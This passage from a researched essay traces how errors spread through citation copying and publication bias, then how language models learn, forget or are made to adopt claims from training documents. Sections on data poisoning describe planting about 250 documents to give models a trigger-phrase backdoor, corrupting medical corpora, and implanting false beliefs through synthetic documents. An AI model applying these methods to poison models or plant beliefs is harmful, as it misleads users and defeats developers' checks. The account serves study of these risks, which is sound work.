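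The share of wrong citations settles slowly, and 4,300 citations are too few for it to settle. Allowing for this lowers the estimate of R to 0.17. With that value, the share would eventually reach nearly 6 percent.

How far a single error spreads depends mostly on how early it appears, because the next author is more likely to copy a misprint that is already in many papers. A misprint that first appears in the nth citation will be in about (N/n)^((1 − R)(1 − M)) citations, on average, by the Nth. With R at 0.22 and M at 1 percent, a misprint in the tenth citation would reach about 100 of the 4,300 citations, while one in the thousandth would reach about three.

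In *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, Simkin and Roychowdhury later applied the method to twelve well-known papers. Their estimates of R ranged from 10 to 58 percent, depending on the paper and the method of calculation. They argue that R could be near 20 percent for all twelve, with the differences due to chance. They conclude that authors copy 70 to 90 percent of citations from other reference lists.

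### From page numbers to claims

New Scientist's *Scientists exposed as sloppy reporters* concluded from this that misconceptions among scientists "spread like weeds", but the misprints don't quite support that broader claim.

Copying a reference does not prove that the author never read the paper, since someone can read a paper closely and still copy its details from a colleague's list to save typing. Simkin and Roychowdhury concede that they cannot rule this out, but they think it more natural to assume that people who copied had not read the original. Jergas and Baethge accept only that such authors probably took the reference from the wrong place, which seems the safer conclusion.

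Some other objections matter less. Authors sometimes repeated their own misprints, and allowing for this raises the simplest estimate of R from 23 to 29 percent. Simkin and Roychowdhury checked 88 of the misprints against the original articles and found that 16 were mistakes in the citation database. Coincidence explains very little, because the most common misprint could have appeared 78 times by chance only if it made up about 40 percent of everyone's slips.

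The more serious problem is that R and M describe errors in page numbers, and their values for claims could be very different. An author can copy a page number without thinking, and a wrong one doesn't affect the argument. An author who repeats a claim usually has to rephrase it, and may notice that it is wrong or distort it further. Nobody has measured R and M for claims. The 8 percent rate of major quotation errors can't serve as M, because it already includes any errors that authors copied from one another.

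Some evidence suggests that authors also copy content. Simkin and Roychowdhury describe a study by Hoerman and Nowicke, who tracked a passage from a book by Ortega. Cole and Cole had introduced three distortions when they quoted it. Of the seven later papers that cited Cole and Cole and quoted the passage, six repeated all three distortions.

A recent example concerns the inverse efficiency score, which psychologists use to combine speed and accuracy in one number. It is a person's average response time divided by the proportion of answers they got right. Liesefeld, Christie and Janczyk (2026), in *Telephone Games*, found 19 papers from 2023 alone that cited a 1978 book chapter as the source of this score. The chapter contains neither the name nor the formula, but even one of its own authors later cited it for the formula.

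The formula does appear in a 1983 book also by Townsend and Ashby, who used it to illustrate a theoretical point and called their measure of accuracy a compromise. The first paper to use the formula in an experiment said that Townsend and Ashby "suggest using" it, and a later paper called this a "recommendation". This is another transmutation, and it had practical consequences. Many researchers use the score to correct for people trading accuracy for speed, which it does badly in simulations. Copying may not explain every wrong attribution, because several authors could have independently misread an ambiguous sentence in the 1983 book.

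### When the published results are themselves misleading

A false claim can become accepted even if every author reads every source and quotes it correctly. Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2018), in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, show how this could happen with a mathematical model of scientists repeatedly testing a single claim. Each test supports the claim or counts against it, and the tests are sometimes wrong, at rates everybody knows. Journals publish all the positive results but only a fraction of the negative ones. Readers see only the published results and update their belief by Bayes' rule as though nothing were missing. Testing stops when they are confident enough to accept the claim as fact or reject it.

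Suppose tests come out positive 5 percent of the time for false claims and 80 percent of the time for true ones. A published positive result then multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 80/5 = 16, and a published negative result divides them by 95/20 = 4.75.

Suppose a false claim is tested 100 times. On average, five tests will be positive and 95 negative. If journals publish every result, readers will reject the claim. But if they publish all five positive results and only five of the negative ones, readers will see five papers for the claim and five against. A reader who starts from even odds and applies the rule to all ten papers will put the odds at 16⁵/4.75⁵, or about 430 to 1 in favor of the claim. This reasoning is sound given what readers assume, because a false claim should produce one positive result in twenty, and they have seen five in ten.

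Each of these ten papers reports its own test, so their origins are independent. A reader who traced every citation and discarded every copy would still reach the wrong conclusion. Counting independent origins works only if tests are published regardless of their results.

It takes about nine published negative results to cancel the five positive ones. With these error rates, new papers push readers toward the false claim on average if journals publish less than about 9 percent of negative results. Many false claims still become accepted at higher publication rates, because luck in the first few tests also matters. Nissen and colleagues consider rates below 20 or 30 percent dangerous, depending on how much evidence readers demand. When tests are less accurate, journals need to publish a larger share of negative results to keep false claims from being accepted. True claims are nearly always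 accepted because publication bias favors them.

The publication rate for negative results can be low enough to cause trouble. Nissen and colleagues cite an analysis of antidepressant trials registered with the US drug regulator. Researchers published 37 of the 38 positive trials. Of the 24 negative trials, they published only three as negative and another five as if they had been positive.

Demanding stronger evidence doesn't solve this. If each new paper raises belief in a false claim on average, a stricter standard only means that readers accept the claim after more papers. With less accurate tests, a stricter standard can even make acceptance more likely, because a chance run of negative results is less likely to get the claim rejected early. P-hacking, which includes trying several analyses and reporting the one that works, increases the risk. If the real rate of false positives is 25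 percent and readers think it is 5 percent, false claims can become accepted even when journals publish every negative result.

The model leaves out several things that would help keep false claims from being accepted as fact. Researchers may lose interest in a claim before anyone settles it, or find that it conflicts with other things they know. Negative results may also become easier to publish once a claim is popular, because they are then surprising. When Nissen and colleagues added this last effect, far fewer false claims were accepted. They did not try to estimate how many accepted facts are false, and the model can't be used to do so without knowing how many negative results go unpublished in each field.

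Publishing negative results helps only if people find them. Later authors rarely cited the papers that weakened the beta amyloid claim, so a neurologist following references would have seen much the same literature if journals had rejected those papers.

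## How many documents does it take for a model to learn a claim?

A language model rarely learns a fact from one document, because each exposure changes the weights only slightly and later training can undo the change. Researchers have measured how many exposures it takes, and their results range from one to more than a thousand. The number depends on the size of the model and the corpus, when the exposures come, and what counts as having learned the claim.

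### Counting documents in a finished corpus

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the documents relevant to each of a set of short-answer trivia questions in the training corpora of several open models. For the question "Where was Dante born?", a relevant document mentions both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, correctly answered about 25 percent of questions with around 10 relevant documents and more than 55 percent of those with around 10,000. On average, each tenfold increase in documents added about ten percentage points.

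A relevant document doesn't always state the fact. Kandpal and colleagues checked a sample of 300 relevant documents and found that 33 percent contained enough information to answer the question, while another 27 percent contained something useful. At that rate, about three or four of every ten relevant documents state the fact.

To test whether questions about rare facts are simply harder, Kandpal and colleagues deleted the documents relevant to a sample of questions, about 30 percent of one corpus, and trained a model again without them. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It hardly changed on questions that had few, because the original model had also done badly on those. The experiment shows that the documents matter, but it doesn't measure how much each additional document adds.

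Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, tested the narrower question of whether a model, given the beginning of a passage from its corpus, would produce the next 50 tokens exactly. The share of passages that a model could complete rose with the logarithm of the number of copies in the corpus, from 2 copies to about 900. Models rarely reproduced a passage with only a few copies. Each tenfold increase in model size added 19 percentage points to the share completed. A model with 6 billion weights completed 33 percent of the passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65 percent when given 450. A short question may therefore fail to bring out something the model has stored.

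Models do memorize some rare passages. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) studied the passages that a family of models could reproduce, excluding those with at least six copies and those that follow an obvious pattern, such as counting. The rest made up 4.5 percent of the memorized passages in a model with 70 million weights and 11.3 percent in one with 12 billion. Many were legal or religious texts, which probably exist in many slightly different versions, so they may have been less rare than the number of exact copies suggests.

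Researchers can't count how many documents in a commercial model's training data contain a claim, so they need a substitute. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) uses the number of times a scientific paper has been cited, since each citing paper repeats its title and authors. Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of 20 topics in computer science and checked the 100 references by hand. Fifteen were correct, 68 referred to real papers but got some details wrong, and 17 referred to papers that do not exist. For the real papers, the similarity between the generated reference and the true one correlated with the logarithm of the citation count at 0.75.

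Niimi reports that GPT-4.1 shifts from making up a paper's details to recalling them at about 90 citations, and recalls them almost word for word from about 1,250. The shift is very gradual. Ninety is the midpoint of a fitted S-shaped curve, and the curve's coefficients imply that similarity to the real details climbs from a quarter to three quarters of its range between about 11 and 740 citations. The 1,250 is the lowest citation count among the nearly perfect references, so it depends on a single paper. GPT-4.1 also produced the list of papers, so the list leaves out any it could not recall at all.

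Among the partly wrong references, titles and first authors became more accurate at fairly low citation counts, while co-authors and journals improved only at around 1,000 citations. Accuracy on the year of publication was unrelated to citation count. A model can therefore learn part of a record and invent the rest. A model can also mix up records that appear often. For a paper with 19,612 citations, GPT-4.1 gave the right lead author but a title that seems to blend the paper with surveys of the same subject.

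### Gaining and losing a fact

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked what happens at each exposure, which counting documents after training doesn't show. They continued the pretraining of partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model, and inserted invented passages, such as an account of the fortieth government of Mars. They inserted some passages once, some ten times in the same words, and some ten times in different words, with 100 training steps between insertions. A training step is one update of the model's weights, based on a batch of texts.

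After each insertion, the model gave a higher probability to the right words in test sentences about the passage, but this gain shrank as training continued on other text. If the next insertion came before the gain had disappeared, the gains added up. Forgetting was fast at first and then slowed, with the remaining share of the gain falling almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps.

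Identical copies produced larger gains than reworded ones, but the model forgot them faster, and by step 2,000 the two had left about the same improvement. Developers usually remove duplicates from a corpus. This gets rid of most reprints of a press release but may leave ten articles that reword it, and those would teach the claim about as well as ten reprints.

The 7-billion-weight version of OLMo gained more from each exposure than the 1-billion-weight version. A version that had already trained on more text did not gain more per exposure than an earlier version of the same size.

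Chang and colleagues infer a learnability threshold, a gap between exposures so long that the model loses the whole gain each time and never learns the fact, however long training lasts. They estimated this gap by extending their forgetting lines to the point where none of the gain remained, and they caution that the real threshold probably differs from one kind of fact to another. Forgetting may also be less complete than it appears, since a model can retain a trace of a fact it no longer gives as an answer.

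### The same texts in a larger corpus

If a model forgets between exposures, the same number of documents should have less effect in a larger corpus, where they are further apart. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Hubble* by training models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights on corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. For each of the four combinations, they trained one model on the ordinary corpus and another on the same corpus with extra texts inserted, including passages from books and Wikipedia, biographies of invented people, chat logs and test questions.

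Wei and colleagues chose at random whether to insert each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with fewer levels for the smaller sets of texts. The texts with many copies were therefore no easier on average than those with few, whereas Kandpal and colleagues could only partly rule out such a difference. Wei and colleagues also searched the corpus for text that matched the insertions and removed 7,540 documents. The inserted copies together made up 0.08 percent of the smaller corpus and 0.016 percent of the larger one.

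On nearly every task, a model trained on 500 billion tokens retained less than a model of the same size trained on 100 billion, after the same number of copies. This dilution effect fits the forgetting that Chang and colleagues observed, since the copies were on average five times as far apart in the larger training set.

Larger models needed fewer copies. One way to measure this is to check whether a model gives higher probabilities to biographies from its corpus than to similar biographies outside it. The table shows how well this check separated the two groups for the larger corpus. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

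| Copies in 500 billion tokens | Model with 1 billion weights | Model with 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A single copy had almost no effect. The larger model, which had eight times as many weights, did about as well with 16 copies as the smaller one did with 64.

The biographies gave details such as a birthplace, a university and an email address. After 16 copies of a biography in the smaller corpus, the model with 8 billion weights supplied a missing detail correctly almost 100 percent of the time when the prompt contained most of the rest of the biography. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt gave only the person's name. Users usually ask about a subject by name, so the figure of 16 copies makes learning look easier than it is in practice. The model also learned some details of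 a biography and not others.

Wei and colleagues also trained models on reworded biographies instead of identical copies. When the prompt contained every other detail, the larger model chose the missing one correctly 89 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent after training on identical copies. When the prompt gave only the name, the larger model did better after training on reworded biographies, at least for those with many copies. Varied wording seems to help a model learn the fact rather than just the text. Ten journalists who each rewrite a press release may therefore do more to spread its claim than ten sites that reprint it. The benefit did not extend to exam questions. Models trained on reworded multiple-choice questions and their answers did no better than guessing on the originals.

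The number of copies needed also depended on the test. Models trained on the smaller corpus answered three sets of test questions more accurately after a single copy. Four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably raised the probability the larger model gave it, but the model began to reproduce such passages word for word only after 16 copies.

To test timing, Wei and colleagues trained six more models with 1 billion weights, inserting the texts only during one half or one quarter of training. When all the insertions came in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorized the texts. When they came in the last quarter, it memorized more than a model trained on the same texts throughout. Memorization faded after the insertions stopped, even for texts with 256 copies. In a shuffled corpus, the documents that state a common claim are spread throughout training, but if only a handful state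 a claim, the number that come near the end varies by chance. The timing results therefore suggest that two models trained on the same corpus in a different order could differ in whether they learn such a rare claim, though the experiment did not test this.

### When 250 documents are enough

A result published the same month, October 2025, seems to contradict dilution. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a fixed number of documents in the training text of models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. One hundred documents were too few at any size. About 250 had a similar effect at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for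 the largest.

The models learned to produce gibberish when a rare trigger phrase appeared in the prompt. They otherwise behaved normally and did not come to treat any statement as true. Souly and colleagues also leave open whether more complex behavior would take more documents. In their small-scale tests, the effects of documents planted in pretraining did not last through post-training. The result therefore doesn't show that 250 web pages can make a chatbot believe a claim.

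### Share of the corpus or number of documents?

Both teams planted a known number of texts in corpora of different sizes. Wei and colleagues found that the share of the corpus mattered, while Souly and colleagues found that only the number of documents mattered. No experiment has compared the two kinds of text in the same models, so any explanation of the difference is an inference.

Model size probably helps explain why Souly and colleagues found a constant number of planted documents across sizes while the Hubble models showed dilution, but it can't be the main reason. The Hubble comparison kept size fixed, whereas Souly and colleagues gave their larger models more text. Larger models learn more from each exposure, which could cancel out the effect of a larger corpus. However, Souly and colleagues also trained each of their two smallest sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text,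 and the planted documents had about the same effect. That fourfold range is close to the fivefold range of the Hubble corpora. When they fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights, even a hundredfold increase in ordinary examples made little difference.

Another possible reason is that hardly any text outside the planted documents contains the trigger phrase, so the model doesn't learn a conflicting response to it. But no other document contradicted the invented biographies either, and dilution still weakened the model's memory of where these people had gone to university.

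The choice of measure explains more. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful when their measure of gibberish rose by more than 50, and by the end of training it had risen by more than 200 in every model with enough planted documents. Because these models all passed the threshold so easily, the test could miss moderate differences between them. But the effect also appeared at similar stages of training in models of different sizes, especially with 500 documents, so the threshold doesn't explain all of the similarity.

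The number of exposures matters for a similar reason. A count of 250 is at the top of the range that Wei and colleagues used, and the table shows perfect scores for both models at 256 copies even in the larger corpus, so dilution has no visible effect on that measure. The effect is easiest to see at intermediate counts, but Souly and colleagues tried only 100, 250 and 500 documents. If a larger corpus had raised the number needed from 120 to 200, their experiment might have missed the increase.

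The models also had to learn different things. All 250 documents taught the same crude response, and any gibberish counted as success. To learn from a biography, a model has to link a particular person to a particular university, despite seeing thousands of similar sentences about other people.

This could affect how fast a model forgets, and a simple calculation shows why the speed of forgetting matters. Suppose each exposure adds one unit of learning, which then fades exponentially with a lifetime of L tokens. If n exposures are evenly spread through a corpus of T tokens, the amount left just after the last one is

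S = (1 − e^(−T/L)) / (1 − e^(−T/(nL)))

When the lifetime L is much longer than the corpus, hardly anything fades and S is close to n, the number of exposures. When L is much shorter than the corpus but longer than the gap between exposures, S is close to L × n/T, so it depends on the claim's share of the corpus, n/T.

With 64 exposures and a lifetime of 5 trillion tokens, S is 63 in a corpus of 100 billion tokens and 61 in one of 500 billion. With a lifetime of 20 billion tokens, S falls from 13 to 3 between the same two corpora. The same learning process can therefore require a nearly constant number of documents when the lifetime is long, but let a larger corpus dilute their effect when it is short. Real forgetting is not exponential, so these values are only illustrative.

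Training on ordinary text constantly changes the weights that link names, cities and universities, but it may seldom disturb a response to a rare phrase. Weak evidence supports this. Souly and colleagues found that further training on ordinary text eroded a trigger response slowly, whereas the Hubble models had lost the texts from the first quarter of training by the end. But Souly and colleagues followed the response for only a few thousand steps, while the Hubble runs lasted about 36,000. A fair test would insert trigger phrases and invented facts into the same corpora, at the same low counts, and measure both on a fine scale.

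A false claim about an invented disease such as bixonimania falls between these two cases, because the name is as rare as a trigger phrase but the claim is a factual one, like a line in a biography. Wei and colleagues note that Meta's Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, 150 times as many as in the smaller Hubble corpus. For Llama 3, 16 copies would still be enough if only the number of documents matters, but it would take 2,400 if only their share of the training data matters. Commercial models often have far more than 8 billion weights, which should lower the second figure. Having to answer from a name alone should raise both. Nobody has measured the true number for a commercial model that large.

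### Claims that compete with the truth

Many harmful false claims are about subjects that already have plenty of accurate text in the training corpus. Alber and colleagues studied such a case in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025). They replaced a small share of a training corpus with medical misinformation, trained models on the altered corpus, and had clinicians judge whether the text the models generated was harmful.

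In one experiment, 2,000 articles of false text about vaccines replaced 0.001 percent of a corpus of 100 billion tokens. Harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8 percent, with a p-value of about 0.04. The effect is small, and the evidence for it is not strong. The experiment measured how often the model wrote something harmful, not whether it had adopted a particular false claim. More worryingly, the corrupted models did as well as clean ones on standard medical tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would not have noticed the problem.

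Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles. This assumes that success depends on the articles' share of the corpus. If it depends on their number instead, 2,000 would still be enough. Their experiment doesn't show which is right. Researchers have needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents to implant a claim that contradicts what a model has already learned, but they used fine-tuning, where the documents come after pretraining and are much more concentrated.

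Alber and colleagues also built a screening method that checks the model's answers rather than its corpus. A program extracts medical relationships from an answer, such as that a drug treats a disease, and looks each one up in a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between medical concepts. If the graph doesn't contain a relationship, the program flags the answer. The method caught 91.9 percent of harmful passages. Its F1 score, which combines that share with the share of flags that are correct, was 85.7 percent. These figures imply that about one flag in five was a false alarm.

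This check doesn't use the model's confidence, so it can catch a false claim that the model states with complete certainty. But it depends on the graph being right and up to date. A true finding too new to be in the graph would look the same as misinformation.

### Effects on other answers

Learning a new text can also change a model's answers to unrelated questions. For the Google DeepMind study *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) taught models 1,320 short texts, one at a time. Each contained one of 12 keywords, such as a color, a country or a job. One text made the odd claim that people most often associate joy with the color vermilion. After learning it, a model also gave vermilion as a possible color for polluted water, sand and human skin.

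Sun and colleagues call this priming. To measure it, they used prompts that shared a theme with the keyword but were otherwise unrelated, such as prompts about the colors of other things. For each prompt, they divided the probability of the keyword after training by its probability before, and averaged the results. A score of 1 means no change on average. Prompts on a different theme, such as countries when the keyword was a color, showed a much weaker effect.

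The best predictor of priming was how surprising the keyword was in its text. Priming usually followed if the model had given the keyword a probability below about one in a thousand before training, and there was little priming above that level. This held for three model families. It suggests that an unexpected false claim will affect a model's other answers more than an ordinary true one will. Sun and colleagues reduced priming by 50 to 95 percent, either by rewording the text to lead up to the surprising word more gradually or by discarding the largest changes to the weights.

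The models were trained on each text 20 to 40 times, but this number doesn't apply to pretraining. Sun and colleagues used batches of eight texts, so the new text made up an eighth of each update that included it. The Hubble models were trained on batches of 1,024 sequences, and an inserted text filled only part of one sequence. Chang and colleagues found that smaller batches increased the immediate gain from each exposure but also made forgetting faster. Priming from a handful of web pages in a huge corpus is therefore likely to be much weaker, though nobody has yet measured it in that setting. If it does occur, testing a model only on the false claim will miss part of the damage.

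## Which claim does a model adopt when its training documents conflict?

On most subjects people ask about, a corpus contains documents that disagree. Pretraining does not require a model to choose between them, because its best prediction matches how often each claim appears, whichever is right. Suppose 60 percent of the documents about a person give one birthplace and 40 percent give another. If the model assigns probability q to the first, its average penalty is −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q), which is lowest when q is 0.6.

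A model can lower its penalty further by using the style of the surrounding text. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021) gives the example of Wikipedia and Reddit, which may contradict each other on a fact. A model can predict both well by giving one version in encyclopedic prose and the other in forum posts. But someone who asks a chatbot where a person was born usually gets one answer, and researchers have tested several factors that could affect which one.

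### How often each claim appears

The formula treats true and false claims alike, but training might still favor the truth indirectly, for example because true statements fit together better. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only reproduced these frequencies would give the correct solution 50 percent of the probability and divide the rest among all the wrong solutions the error generator could produce. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights gave the correct solution 59 percent. When all the errors followed one false rule, the figure was 49 percent, so the truth had no advantage. Models with up to 3 billion weights showed much the same contrast.

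The same thing happened with Wikipedia paragraphs that replaced every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo". The truth did have some advantage over one false rule of a different kind, and Krestnikov can't explain why. Still, the experiments suggest that a model can discount errors that follow no pattern, but mostly can't discount errors that are consistent with one another. A birthplace doesn't follow from any rule, so there is little reason to expect the true one to be easier to learn than a false one.

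When the errors were consistent, the model's preference depended mainly on how often each rule appeared in training. When the false rule supplied 60 percent of the solutions, the model preferred the false solution in 72 percent of comparisons. When it supplied 80 percent, the figure rose to 90 percent.

Copied errors are more harmful than independent ones. If four of ten documents give a wrong birthplace and each names a different city, a model that matches the frequencies in its training documents will give each wrong city a probability of about 10 percent, against 60 percent for the right one. If the four documents copied the same mistake, the model will give that wrong city 40 percent, and only a few more copies would make it more probable than the right one.

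Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, looked for the effect of frequency in models trained on ordinary text by counting the documents that contained both the subject of a fact and each possible answer. The film *La Promesse* came from Belgium, but its title appeared with "Belgium" in 87 documents and with "France" in 3,420. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, answered "France". In 38 percent of its failures, GPT-J chose a word that appeared with the subject in more documents than the right answer did.

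That share rose to 95 percent for the rarest facts, partly because almost any plausible wrong answer will have a higher count when the right answer hardly ever appears with the subject. Better evidence that frequency matters comes from a crude rule that picks the candidate of the right type that shares the most documents with the subject. The rule was right for about 60 percent of the facts, which matched GPT-J. These counts were also linked to accuracy in much larger models, including GPT-4.

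These counts include every document in which the words appear together, whether or not it states a claim. Probably very few of the 3,420 documents said that *La Promesse* was a French production. Zhang, Li and Wu likewise argue in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* that models learning from a limited number of texts tend to learn which words occur together instead of the fact that connects them. A model can therefore learn a false association even if no one wrote the false claim.

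In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) tested how false statements affect a finished model during continued pretraining, which developers use to update models with new text. They paired each of 52 well-established facts, such as that hockey players hit a puck, with a plausible falsehood, such as that they hit a ball. They then wrote both versions in styles such as those of encyclopedias, news reports and forums, and trained models with between 500 million and 7 billion weights on different mixtures of the two.

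| False share of the new texts | Answers giving the false claim |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 5–9 percent |
| 50 percent | 27–33 percent |
| 90 or 100 percent | over 55 percent, and about 64 percent in the largest model |

The abstract of *Layer of Truth* gives the figure of over 55 percent for the range from 50 to 100 percent false texts, which doesn't match the results at 50. Between a quarter and a third of answers were unclear at every level, so the false claims mostly replaced correct answers rather than making the models vaguer. The change often came suddenly after a long stable period. When all the new texts were false, it became visible after about 1,000 training steps of four texts each, or about 80 texts per fact.

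Eighty is a small number, but the new training data contained only statements about these 52 facts, whereas a real update would dilute them with other text. The training also damaged the models more generally. Their scores on a test of common sense fell sharply, and late in training their explanations of the false answers broke down into repetition.

### How plausible the claim already is

When trained on equal numbers of true and false texts, Churina and colleagues' models still gave somewhat more correct answers than false ones, probably because they had learned the right answers in their original pretraining. Slocum and colleagues studied the influence of earlier knowledge directly by trying to implant 24 false claims at four levels of plausibility.

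| Grade | Example of a false claim |
|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 |
| Earlier events | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 |
| Subtle technical errors | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious errors | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

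For each claim, Slocum and colleagues wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true. They used a language model to write 40,000 documents set in that world, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. For comparison, they also tried stating the claim in the model's instructions and, separately, editing particular weights directly.

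Three groups of tests then measured belief depth. Tests of generality checked whether the model used the claim in tasks that didn't mention it. For example, a model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F might have to write code for a smart oven or estimate what a bakery spends on equipment maintenance. The fine-tuned models used most of the false claims in such tasks, although less often when the claim was egregious. So did models that had the claim in their instructions. Models whose weights had been edited directly mostly failed to do so.

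Slocum and colleagues challenged false claims that models had either learned through fine-tuning or read in their instructions. They told the models that they had been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, and also had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Models that had only read the claim in their instructions often abandoned it, but fine-tuned models usually defended it. One had been trained on the false claim that Kansas voters narrowly removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022. Voters actually rejected the proposal. When challenged on how such a close vote could have such immediate effects, the model described high turnout in rural counties, a detail from the invented story.

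More reasoning didn't help either. Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, rarely switched from one claim to the other while reasoning, even when told to look for contradictions. Only belief in egregious claims was fragile. For example, the model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but identified it as wrong when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

The third group of tests examined the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A probe is a simple classifier that learns from these numbers to tell true statements from false ones. Probes trained on ordinary facts classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts those claims replaced as false. The egregious claims were again the exception.

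A stricter probe, trained on a smaller model with many implanted claims, looked for any pattern that distinguished the false ones. It missed all the false claims about recent events and three of the five about earlier events. It detected most of the others, but this doesn't prove that the model disbelieved them, because the synthetic documents used words of surprise unusually often and the probe may have been detecting those words.

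A model's probabilities before fine-tuning predicted fairly well which claims it would later accept. Slocum and colleagues gave the model multiple-choice questions with the true and false versions of each claim as answers, and recorded the log-probability of the false one. Across the 24 claims, this log-probability accounted for about 60 percent of the variation in later belief on most tests (r² near 0.6). The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted belief less well.

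An invented disease such as bixonimania ranks near the top of the plausibility scale because no older document contradicts it. The results for recent events should carry less weight, because the researchers created the false claims by reversing surprising real events, and the original model often assigned the false version a high probability before any further training.

Belief usually emerged after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 million to 5 million tokens. Belief in egregious claims kept rising with more documents. With the length of training held fixed, a small set of documents repeated many times implanted the more plausible claims about as well as 40,000 separate documents. For one egregious claim, however, cutting the number of separate documents to 2,000 lowered belief from 80 to 50 percent.

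Pretraining could require many more false documents, because they would be a smaller share of the data and wouldn't all come at the end. Here they made up half of the training data, whereas 2,000 of them would be less than a ten-millionth of the tokens used to train Llama 3. Each document here was also written to reinforce the claim, while a web page may only mention it in passing.

Without precautions, concentrated training also made the models bring up the false claim where it didn't belong. One model that had learned a false story about the approval of a drug for ALS, a nerve disease, mentioned the drug when asked about careers in health policy. A few scattered pages would be unlikely to have this effect. The experiments therefore show how a model behaves once it has learned a false claim thoroughly, but they are weaker evidence that a handful of pages could teach it the claim that well.

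### How credible the source looks

Slocum and colleagues found almost no sign that models in training give more weight to reputable sources, as a careful reader would. They revised their documents to attribute the false claims to well-known people and institutions, to believable invented ones, or to nobody in particular, and all three versions implanted the claims equally well. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

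Models can favor claims from some kinds of text over others. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 on contradictory biographies of 1,000 invented people. For each person, five texts in one style gave one set of details, and five in another style gave a different set. The model favored details from newspaper-style texts over those from novel-style texts in 64 percent of comparisons, and over those from social media posts in 61 percent. It favored details from correctly spelled texts over those from badly spelled ones in 60 percent. The model still favored the newspaper details when the test sentences were written like a novel, so it was not simply matching the style of the question.

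Li and colleagues then tested where such preferences come from. They added invented newspaper names to some biographies and made one group of these newspapers agree with most of the other texts about the same people. The model then preferred that group's version of new people's lives, even though neither version had a majority. Similar training also changed the model's existing preference for newspaper style. That preference disappeared when the additional texts supported newspapers and novels equally, and reversed when they supported the novels nine times out of ten.

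In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2024) removed any cue that a model might recognize from pretraining. They gave famous people random aliases, then trained a model with 2.8 billion weights on definitions that linked an alias to a person and on questions and answers that gave facts about the alias. Each definition began with one of two meaningless tags. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the questions and answers, while those with the other never did.

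In a second stage, the model saw definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, but no questions about them. It learned more from the definitions with the reliable tag. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this, so the first stage must have changed how the model learned. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs, and first became noticeable in models with about 1 billion weights.

On a direct test of who an alias stood for, the model did better with definitions that had an entirely new tag than with those that had the unreliable tag, as expected. But on some questions it also did better with the new tag than with the reliable one, which fits poorly with the idea that it had learned to trust a source. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this. The effect also weakened with larger training batches, although those made learning worse in general.

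The three studies are compatible if a source affects what a model learns only after the model has seen many examples of whether that source agrees with other texts. In the experiments by Li and colleagues and by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, a style or tag predicted this agreement across many examples. Slocum and colleagues changed only who made the claim, and no rival documents contradicted it. In pretraining, the format of a large reference site may appear often enough to have an effect, but a professor's name on three web pages probably does not. Neither experiment that found a preference used a real pretraining corpus, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

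A model is also more likely to adopt a source's errors when the source is usually right. In one version of the experiment, the reliable tag was right for 95 percent of the people, and the model learned the false definitions with that tag more readily than true definitions with the unreliable tag. If a model infers a source's reliability from its agreement with other texts, a source that repeats a widely copied error can look reliable.

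### Agreement and variety among the documents

Slocum and colleagues found that how the documents related to each other mattered more than how authoritative each one seemed. They started with poor documents that contradicted parts of an invented story, stated its claim vaguely and contained unfilled placeholders for names. Making the documents consistent with the story, or making them state it more directly, greatly strengthened the model's belief, while making them more realistic had much less effect.

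Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but changed the number of prompts used to generate them, from one prompt that produced only paraphrases to many that produced different kinds of document. The models answered direct questions about the claim almost equally well in every case, but those trained on varied documents used it much more in indirect reasoning.

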